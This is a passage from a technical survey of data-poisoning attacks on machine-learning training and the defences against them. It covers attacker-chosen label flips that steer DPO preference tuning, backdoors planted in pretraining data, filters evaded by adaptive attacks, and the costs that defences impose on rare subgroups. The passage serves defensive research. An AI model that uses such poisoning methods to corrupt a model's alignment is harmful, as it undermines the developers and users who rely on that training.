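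$$\ell=-\ln\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The setting β, often 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

This is the logistic loss with $z$ as the margin. Flipping a comparison swaps the two answers, which turns $z$ into $-z$. A correctly labelled pair pushes $z$ up with a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(-z)$, and the same pair with its label flipped pushes $z$ down with a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(z)$. Both magnitudes are one half when training starts, and neither can exceed 1. Once the model favours the better answer with $z=2$, the magnitude is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the flipped one, so flipped pairs gain relative influence as the model learns.

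Some flipped labels are ordinary mistakes. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25% of the feedback in HH, a widely used Anthropic preference dataset, is inconsistent. Most robust versions of DPO treat such errors as random, with the same flip probability ε for every pair. But an attacker who controls some annotators' accounts can choose which pairs to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents two methods for choosing flips that steer DPO towards the attacker's chosen model.

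### Losses built for random errors

An early remedy, conservative DPO, mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label, in proportions $1-\varepsilon$ and ε. Training then stops pushing a pair apart once the model gives the recorded winner a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased, because its average over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the opposite label's loss instead:

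$$\hat\ell(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the average of $\hat\ell$ is $\ell(z)$, because the terms in $\ell(-z)$ cancel and the coefficient of $\ell(z)$ is $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)=1$.

The guarantee is for log-linear policies, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. With $d$ features and $n$ pairs, the error in the learned parameters is at most on the order of

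$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

provided the starting model's answers cover the feature space well. Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, or 6.25 times as many at a flip rate of 30%. The theory also assumes that the developer knows ε. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation in practice.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) avoid estimating ε in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. Their method, Dr. DPO, weights each pair in proportion to $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$, so pairs the model already fits count for more. They derive it from distributionally robust optimisation, although the usual worst case there would give more weight to pairs the model fits badly.

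Wu and colleagues also state that the loss on an ideal, correctly ranked distribution near the data is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. This bound cannot hold for every nearby distribution, because it can fail even for the data themselves. For two equally common pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and $\beta'=0.1$, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17, but the average loss is 0.55. The bound does hold for the reweighting that favours pairs the model already fits, but this helps only if the model is mostly right.

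Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa and colleagues, multiplies a pair's influence by $\sigma(z)^\gamma$, much as generalised cross-entropy does in classification. A flipped pair's influence then falls to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. The table shows how strongly one recorded comparison affects $z$ under each loss, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $\beta' = 1$ (before dividing by the average weight) and $\gamma = 2$.

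| Loss | Model agrees with the label ($z=3$) | Model is undecided ($z=0$) | Model disagrees ($z=-3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Robust DPO | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

The gradient formula of Wu and colleagues implies that the influence of a flipped preference label returns to zero under Dr. DPO, although Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses under which it never does.

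Robust DPO gives every pair a larger gradient than plain DPO does, including the flipped pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the increase helps on average because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. That is true of random flips, but an attacker can choose pairs whose extra gradients all point in the same direction. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO have a different weakness, because they reduce the weight of pairs that disagree with the model's current preferences. If an attacker flips most of the comparisons on one topic, the model learns the flipped preference there, and the remaining correctly labelled pairs lose weight.

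These losses do help against random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the comparisons flipped. Reviews from robust DPO scored 0.99 on average, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on HH. With 40% of the training labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.83% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 57.11% for robust DPO and 55.23% for DPO. Much of Dr. DPO's lead over DPO was present without any added flips (66.22% against 63.63%), perhaps because HH already contains many errors.

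Other distributionally robust versions of DPO address changes in the data after training. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a shift in the prompts, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against errors in the estimated probability that people prefer one answer. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces two methods, WDPO and KLDPO, for handling shifts in preferences. KLDPO gives extra weight to pairs with high losses.

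### Trim-K

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) introduces Trim-K Robust-DPO, which is designed for label flips chosen by an attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai also developed the flipping attack, and they know of no earlier version of DPO built for such an attacker. Like TRIM for regression, Trim-K Robust-DPO leaves out a fixed number of points, but it chooses them before training and without using their losses.

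This is possible because, for log-linear policies, flipping a pair's label shifts its gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current parameters. Let $v$ be the features of the winning answer minus those of the losing one. The gradient of an honest pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$, and after a flip it is $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the shift is exactly $\beta v$. Its length, $s=\beta\|v\|$, is the pair's impact score. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of $v$, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot alter the scores.

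The defender calculates all the scores once, drops the $K$ highest-scoring pairs, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest, without trying to identify which pairs the attacker flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked $r$ among the top $K$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. This is almost the same as dropping the top $K$ pairs when $\tau$ is small, and almost the same as plain DPO when $\tau$ is large.

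The theorem compares the gradient that the defender uses with the gradient of DPO on the full, clean dataset. Suppose there are $N$ pairs, the $K$ largest scores add up to $S_K$, and the largest score among the remaining pairs is δ. If the attacker flips at most $K$ pairs, the two gradients differ by at most

$$\frac{K\delta+S_K}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term is the clean bias, the error that dropping pairs would cause even if every label were correct. The second is the surviving attack, the most error that $K$ label flips among the remaining pairs can cause.

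With no defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $S_K/N$. The theorem's bound adds two non-negative terms to this, so it cannot be lower than the bound for undefended DPO. Features have a length of at most 1, so no score exceeds $2\beta$. With 10,000 pairs, $K=100$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bounds are as follows.

| Impact scores | Clean bias | Surviving attack | Trim-K total | Undefended DPO |
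|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 | 0.0020 |
| 100 at 0.2, the rest at 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |

In the second case, trimming removes three quarters of the attacker's possible effect, but the allowance for clean bias is larger than that reduction. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to prefer Trim-K to plain DPO. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantees are not a ranking of methods or a prediction of which will do best against a particular attack.

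This allowance may overstate the bias because it assumes that every honest pair has its maximum influence. At the start of training each pair has half that influence, so in the second case the bias is at most 0.00125 and the total at most about 0.0018. Trimming then has a slightly better guarantee than no defence, but only at the start of training.

A second theorem states that the trained model's parameters end up no further from those of clean DPO than the gradient bound divided by μ, the lowest curvature of the trimmed loss. This requires that training uses the whole dataset at every step, starts from the same point as clean DPO and stays within a fixed distance of the starting model. The features of the remaining pairs must also vary in every direction in which the parameters can move. Without positive curvature, a constant error in the gradient could push the parameters further from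 the clean solution at every step. But the curvature can be tiny. If every score is 0.2 and there are 384 features, μ is at most 0.000026, so the theorem cannot guarantee a distance below about 230. In one of the team's tests, which used a β of 1, plain DPO under attack ended up only about 31 from the clean solution.

Yang and colleagues therefore also tested versions with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting model. The penalty adds curvature, but it also pulls the model away from the clean DPO solution.

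### Where trimming helped and where it hurt

The main test used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit. A fixed embedding model turned each prompt and answer into 384 numbers, and the policy was a linear score computed from those numbers. The attacker flipped 30% of the pairs, and the defender knew this percentage.

One attack flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores. The other used a method from the team's earlier paper, which repeatedly picks the flip whose gradient shift best matches the total shift the attacker needs. Its target was a model as far from the starting model as the clean solution, but in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues call this attack targeted, but its aim is close to that of an availability attack.

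The table shows the KL divergence between each policy and clean DPO over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Lower is better, but the divergence measures closeness to clean DPO, not the quality of the answers.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Mirror-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
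| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Robust DPO worked best against random flips, but it did worst against the mirror-image attack, where it was far more harmful than no defence. A developer who adopts it to handle noisy annotators may make a deliberate attack more damaging.

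Trim-K did very well against the highest-impact flips, but that attack flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K drops. Against the mirror-image attack, it did worse than plain DPO. It dropped only 42% of the flipped pairs, leaving nearly 28,000 in place, and discarded as many honest pairs. The share of flipped labels fell only from 30% to about 25%, and the training data lost many of its most informative honest comparisons.

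With the penalty, Trim-K was closer to clean DPO than plain DPO was under both chosen attacks. Most of the improvement against the mirror-image attack came from the penalty, which alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming reduced it further to 0.118. Trimming by score worked better against both chosen attacks than dropping the same number of pairs at random, but random dropping was slightly better on clean data and against random flips.

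WDPO and KLDPO diverged least from clean DPO under the mirror-image attack, but they diverged almost as much with no attack, so their steady results do not make them good defences.

Smaller tests used 6,000 training pairs from each of the SHP, HH and UltraFeedback datasets. They used the mirror-image attack and measured the divergence over only two answers per prompt, so the numbers are not comparable with those above.

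| Dataset | Pairs flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

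At 5%, the penalty did more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues call their 30% setting a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do, so the 5% row may be more relevant to many developers.

### A misjudged K

The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than $K$ pairs, but setting $K$ too high discards honest data. When Yang and colleagues assumed 48,000 flips on the clean SHP data, Trim-K differed from clean DPO by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007.

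They also fixed the true flip rate at 20% on the three smaller datasets and varied the assumed rate from 0% to 32%. Without the penalty, a higher assumed rate generally made results worse. On HH, the divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32%. With the penalty, the assumed rate hardly mattered, and the divergence on HH stayed between 0.063 and 0.064.

Choosing $K$ by results did not recover the true rate either. When Yang and colleagues picked the value that brought the policy closest to clean DPO on held-out pairs, they chose no trimming in eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty. With the penalty, they mostly chose 32%. A real defender could not choose $K$ this way, because it requires the clean DPO policy for comparison.

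### Beyond linear scores

In a neural network, the gradient shift from a flip depends on the current parameters, so scores calculated before training go out of date and the theorems no longer apply. Yang and colleagues tried Trim-K on a network with eight hidden units and 272 parameters, again on top of fixed embeddings. With 30% of the pairs flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K. Adding the penalty lowered these to 0.141 and 0.115. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106. The pattern matches the linear tests, but a result from a network this small is weak evidence about a language model with billions of parameters.

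The losses designed for random errors have been tested on a much larger scale. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH, where robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51.20% and DPO improved it by 45.78%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, Wu and colleagues reported a win rate of 63.67% for Dr. DPO and 59.05% for DPO.

Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the comparisons at random and fine-tuned models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, training only a small set of added weights to save memory. Hölder-DPO won 63.1% and 64.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, about five percentage points more than DPO in each case. They also used Hölder-DPO on a smaller model to find and remove suspect labels in HH. Plain DPO on the cleaned data then did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

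None of these larger tests used flips chosen by an attacker. The tests with attacker-chosen flips trained only a few hundred parameters on top of fixed embeddings. Among the methods in earlier sections, RandEigen's robust averaging worked on BERT, and FLORAL replaced the last layer of RoBERTa, but BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than the Llama models.

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning. Pretraining has no comparisons between answers, so the preference losses cannot protect it from the few hundred documents that are enough to plant a simple backdoor. Clipping and robust averaging do not need comparisons, but these experiments do not show how either would perform in pretraining.

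## Testing the defence and measuring its costs

Trim-K did worse than no defence under the mirror-image attack, but a defender who had tested it only against the highest-impact flips would have deployed it. To avoid this mistake, a defender needs to test with adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works and tries to get round it. The defender also needs to measure how much the defence harms performance when nobody attacks, because much of that harm can fall on groups too small to noticeably affect overall accuracy.

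### A floor and a ceiling for accuracy

A certificate gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the worst attack within the budget. Running any attack within that budget gives an upper bound, since the worst attack does at least as much damage. A test report should include both, because the upper bound alone doesn't show how much further a better attack could reduce accuracy. If the report gives only the lower bound, readers can't tell whether a low value comes from a weak defence or a loose proof.

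In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied SVMs trained on the points that pass an outlier filter. A single calculation gave them both the upper limit on the loss, described two sections ago, and a set of planted points that often comes close to that limit. They first assumed a filter that removed points far from the true centre of each class, and an attacker who added 30 points for every 100 clean ones. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, and the certified worst possible error was 7%. On the photographs of dogs and fish, the figures were 4% and 10%.

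These certificates assume that the model's error on the clean training data is close to its error on new data, and that the filter removes few clean points that matter. More seriously, no defender knows the true centres. When the filter had to estimate them from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error on the two digits to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues could certify this filter only against much smaller attacks, of up to 5%. A useful certificate therefore has to cover the defence the developer will actually run, including every step that uses the poisoned data.

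The upper limit on accuracy also falls as attacks improve. On the IMDB film reviews, the 2017 attack raised the error from 12% to 23% by adding 3% of planted reviews. A year later, an attack in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) raised it to 29% with the same number of planted reviews. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes the wider pattern as an arms race, in which each new defence counters the latest attack and the next attack defeats that defence.

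### Filters against an attacker who knows them

Koh and colleagues tested five common filters. One removed points far from the centre of their class, and another did the same but measured distance only along the line between the two class centres. A third removed points with high losses, a fourth removed points far from their nearest neighbours, and a fifth removed points outside the few directions in which most of the data vary. Each filter dropped the most suspicious 5% of each class, and they then trained an SVM on the rest.

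The five filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but they all failed against attacks designed to evade them, which the earlier ones were not. On the Enron emails, adding 3% poisoned data (about 124 emails) raised the error from 3% to about 24%, even with the filter that worked best.

The loss filter matters most here because it is close to a single round of TRIM. It fits a model to all the data and drops the points that fit worst. The filter held the error to 10.0% against an attack that ignored it, but an improved version of the attack that took it into account got past it. Planted points can do damage without having high losses, because a model that has already moved towards them fits them well. TRIM repeats the fitting and dropping, which Koh and colleagues did not test, but its first round has the same weakness. TRIM's error bound also does not help if the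 algorithm stops at a local minimum.

The loss filter became useful again, greatly reducing the damage, when the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected or unexpectedly stopped training after a single pass through the data. The attacks remained effective against the other four filters. A defender could therefore try keeping the training details secret, but a determined attacker may discover them. Other gaps in the attacker's knowledge mattered less, and an attacker who had never seen the test emails still raised the error to 19.0%.

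With the filter based on distance from the class centres, a stronger penalty on large weights generally raised the error under attack, even though it limits how far any one point can move the model. The SVM became less able to fit the clean and planted emails at the same time, and lost accuracy on the clean ones. By contrast, a penalty greatly improved the certificates in the label-smoothing tests, so a setting that helps against label flips may not help against planted points.

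A developer also cannot assume that results from one dataset will hold on another. The attacks did much less harm to SVMs on the two digits or on the dogs and fish than on the emails and reviews. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* partly explains this difference with an upper limit on the damage to a linear classifier. The limit is low when the classes are far apart and tightly clustered, and when the attacker has little room to place points along the direction that separates them. An attacker has far more room with word counts in emails than with pixels, which have a fixed range.

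Testing a defence on one's own data can be quick. One of the attacks by Koh and colleagues took 27 seconds on two processor cores to raise the error on the Enron dataset to 17%.

### Defences that do worse than nothing

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published tests of TRIM, Sever and Huber's loss against attackers who tried to avoid detection. They used four regression datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. They attacked linear regression on all four, and small neural networks on the loan and heart data. The attacker planted up to 45% of the training points without knowing which defence the developer used. A setting controlled how the attacker weighed damage against avoiding detection.

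They measured each defence by its test defence gain, the percentage by which it reduces the error on clean test data:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{E_{\text{undefended}}-E_{\text{defended}}}{E_{\text{undefended}}}\times 100\%$$

A gain of 100% means that the defence removed all the error, and a negative gain means that the developer would have done better without it.

Dropping suspicious points can make a model worse, as a line fitted through the origin shows. Suppose 70 honest points lie at $x=1$, $y=1$ and 30 planted points lie at $x=3$, $y=0$. Ordinary training gives a slope of 70/340, or 0.21, where the right slope is 1. The honest points then have residuals of 0.79 and the planted ones only 0.62. Even when given the correct number of planted points, TRIM will typically drop 30 honest points and keep all the planted ones. The slope falls to 0.13, the squared error on honest data rises from 0.63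 to 0.76, and the gain is −20%.

With 80 honest points and 20 planted ones, the planted points have the larger residuals, so TRIM removes all of them and the gain is 100%. This changes when planted points make up a quarter of the data.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw a similar switch in a synthetic test with one input. TRIM was given the exact number of planted points and worked when they made up 20% of the data, but above about 24% it began to miss some. They suspect that, as before, the fitted line moves so far towards the planted points that the honest ones have larger errors. In another synthetic example, limiting how extreme the planted points could be was enough to make TRIM reject several honest points and none of the planted ones.

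On the real datasets, even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defences reduced the error only while fewer than about 15% of the points were planted, and increased it beyond that. When the attacker cared mostly about avoiding detection, most of the defences had negative gains. Huber's loss did poorly on every dataset except the appliances dataset. On the loan data, the defences generally did worse with neural networks than with linear regression.

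Part of this is due to the set-up. The defences that required a preset number of points to reject always rejected 40% of the data, whatever share was planted. When 10% was planted, this discarded at least a third of the honest points, so a lower rejection rate might have turned some negative gains into positive ones. Huber's loss drops no points, and its poor results are probably due to leverage, since the attacker could choose inputs as well as targets.

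A negative gain against one attack also does not prove that a defence is useless, because an attacker facing an undefended model would choose a different attack. Suppose a blatant attack produces an error of 40% without the defence and 8% with it, while a stealthy attack produces 12% without it and 15% with it. The gain against the stealthy attack is −25%, but the highest error that either attack can cause has fallen from 40% to 15%. Negative gains against the attack that aimed only at damage are therefore more worrying, because the undefended model did better than the defended one even against the most harmful attack in the study.

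### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, that needs neither an assumed contamination rate nor any trusted data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation. This combines the estimated noise in the data with the uncertainty about the model's weights, and tends to grow when planted points are inconsistent with clean ones. BayesClean accepts points within 0.5 standard deviations of their prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. It uses the same two limits for every dataset and poisoning rate.

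The wider band helps when a large share of the data is poisoned. BayesClean outperformed most of the other defences once more than 20% to 30% of the points were poisoned, even under stealthy attacks. At low poisoning rates, it did about as well as the others against attacks that aimed only to cause damage.

Its cost on clean data could be high. Nobody inspected the flagged points in the experiments, and BayesClean rejected them too. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, 62% of them lie more than half a standard deviation from the prediction, so the rule as described would discard most of a clean training set. (The formula in the paper compares the absolute value of the target with that of the shifted prediction, which does not give quite the same region, so a developer should check which version the code uses.)

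Results on neural networks were weaker, as expected for a filter built on a linear model. BayesClean also has no error bound, and the attack in these tests targeted undefended regression. Koh and colleagues recommend testing every defence against an attacker who knows about it, which has not yet been done for BayesClean.

### What rare groups lose

Trimming, clipping and voting all reduce the influence of unusual points. A legitimate point from a rare group can have a large loss and a large gradient, and may look just like a poisoned one.

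Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why no algorithm can fully avoid this problem. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, so a training set of $n$ examples will contain only one example from some of them. That example may come from a subpopulation so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, or from one with a frequency of about $1/n$, where learning the example's label improves predictions for the whole subpopulation. The algorithm cannot tell from a single example which case applies, so to be accurate it has to learn the labels of both kinds.

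Feldman calculates how much error increases when an algorithm fails to fit examples that are the only ones from their subpopulations. The calculation uses a standard long-tailed distribution over 50,000 subpopulations, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit these examples has an error about seven percentage points higher. The calculation assumes the hardest case, where the rest of the data give no clue to a rare example's label, but real image data usually give some.

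The conflict with robust training follows from Feldman's definition of memorisation. An algorithm has memorised an example if it predicts the example's label after training on it, but probably would not have done so without it. If a model's prediction on a training example has a pointwise certificate against one deletion, removing that example would not change the prediction, so the model cannot have memorised it. Differential privacy also limits memorisation. With ten classes, a model trained without any examples from a rare subpopulation might predict the label of one correctly with a probability of 10%. Training on that example at a privacy parameter of 0.5 raises the probability to at most 16.5%, ignoring the small allowance δ.

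In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set to 500, compared with about 6,000 for other digits, and trained the same network with and without DP-SGD. Without DP-SGD, the network correctly classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD's clipping and noise, accuracy fell to 77% on the 8s but only to 98% on the 2s. Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, so most of the drop came from combining them.

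A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and early in ordinary training their average gradient had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping therefore removed much more of the signal from the 8s, and the rest was weak compared with the noise. Since about a tenth of the test images are 8s, a fall of 20 points on that digit lowers overall accuracy by only two points. The privacy parameter was 6.23, which is too high for the simple certificate in the section on clipping to cover even one changed point.

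When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, DP-SGD also reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. In another test, it reduced accuracy more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets.

Recent work confirms the effect but suggests it is less uniform. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that private training kept accuracy for majority groups while accuracy for under-represented groups collapsed, in some cases almost to zero. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces the difference to unequal amounts of data, clipping, and how strong each group's distinguishing features are, so a group can fare worse even if it is not small. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier suggestion that the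 problem disappears if developers tune settings such as the learning rate specifically for private training. Tuning often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness, but did not reliably remove the gap. The results also depended on the measure used. On an income dataset, DP-SGD had a negative effect on the difference in accuracy between men and women, but not on the difference in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

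A partial remedy is to stop the clipping limit from falling too low. Some versions of DP-SGD adjust the limit during training, and *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) adds a minimum, which improved accuracy on the worst-performing class. However, a higher limit also lets poisoned examples influence training more.

The best evidence on filtering comes from Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*. They tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training points with isolated gradients. One task was to tell blond from non-blond celebrities in photographs, where blond men were the rarest group. The attacker had planted a backdoor in 1% of the images. EPIc defeated the attack but removed blond men at about the same rate as poisoned images. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 54.8% when the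 researchers stopped EPIc from removing any blond men to 40.5% when they let it run normally, while overall accuracy stayed at 94%. They found the same pattern in federated learning with defences that take the median or a trimmed mean of the clients' updates.

Giving extra weight to rare groups does not solve the problem if the developer has no group labels. Methods for this case look for examples that are hard for the model, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that they also select poisoned examples. On the celebrity photographs, one such method selected nearly all the poisoned images, and the backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images from getting extra weight. Combining such a method with EPIc also failed, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many of the rare images, and looser settings left enough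 poison for the reweighting to amplify.

### An acceptance procedure

A developer can turn these findings into six steps to complete before deploying a defence.

1. **Set aside a trusted test set.** It should come from a source that the attacker cannot write to, with labels from people the developer trusts. At an accuracy of 95%, it takes about 1,900 examples to bring the standard error down to half a percentage point. The developer should choose settings on separate trusted data, or the final figures will be too optimistic. With enough trusted data to train a good model, there is no need for the untrusted data at all, as Koh and colleagues point out.
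2. **Run the defence on clean data.** The developer trains with and without the defence on data free of poison, or on the nearest substitute. Müller and colleagues require that a defence should not harm an unpoisoned dataset, because the true contamination rate may well be zero.
3. **Vary the assumed and the true contamination rate separately.** The developer plants known amounts of poison, for example 0%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and runs the defence on each version with each of the five rates as its assumption. That makes 25 runs. Partition voting doesn't need an assumed rate, and a single set of votes gives its certificates at every budget, which helps to offset the cost of training so many models.
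4. **Report every result by subgroup.** This includes the clean run. A subgroup with 100 test examples and an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three points, which is enough to notice a fall like the one on the 8s but not a fall of two or three points.
5. **Attack the finished defence.** The attacker in this test should know the code, the training data and any thresholds, and should try planted points with small losses and gradients as well as extreme ones. Each attack should first succeed against a model it was meant to beat, since an attack that never works is no evidence for the defence. The developer keeps the worst result, not the average.
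6. **Calculate certified accuracy at the planned budget.** It belongs next to the accuracy under the strongest attack, for the same test inputs and the same budget. A collective certificate is the better choice against an availability attack, where one is available.

The developer should reject the defence if, at any contamination rate within the planned budget, its worst result under attack is no better than the undefended model's. Each model has to be tested against the attacks that damage it most, or the comparison could mislead, as the stealthy attack did in the example above. A defence that fails this test reduces accuracy and adds computation without providing protection, however well it performed against older attacks. If it fails only when the assumed rate is wrong, the developer should still reject it unless there is a reliable way to find the right rate.

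A drop in a subgroup's accuracy on clean data is also a reason to reject the defence if it takes that accuracy below what the application can tolerate. Those users would get worse predictions every day, whether or not anyone ever attacks. The developer should set the minimum accuracy before seeing the results.

Low certified accuracy is weaker evidence against a defence, because the proof may be loose. If accuracy is 90% under the strongest attack tested but the certificate guarantees only 40%, the developer may still reasonably deploy the model, but cannot promise more than 40%. If the application needs a guarantee, as a medical device might, the certified accuracy must meet the requirement.
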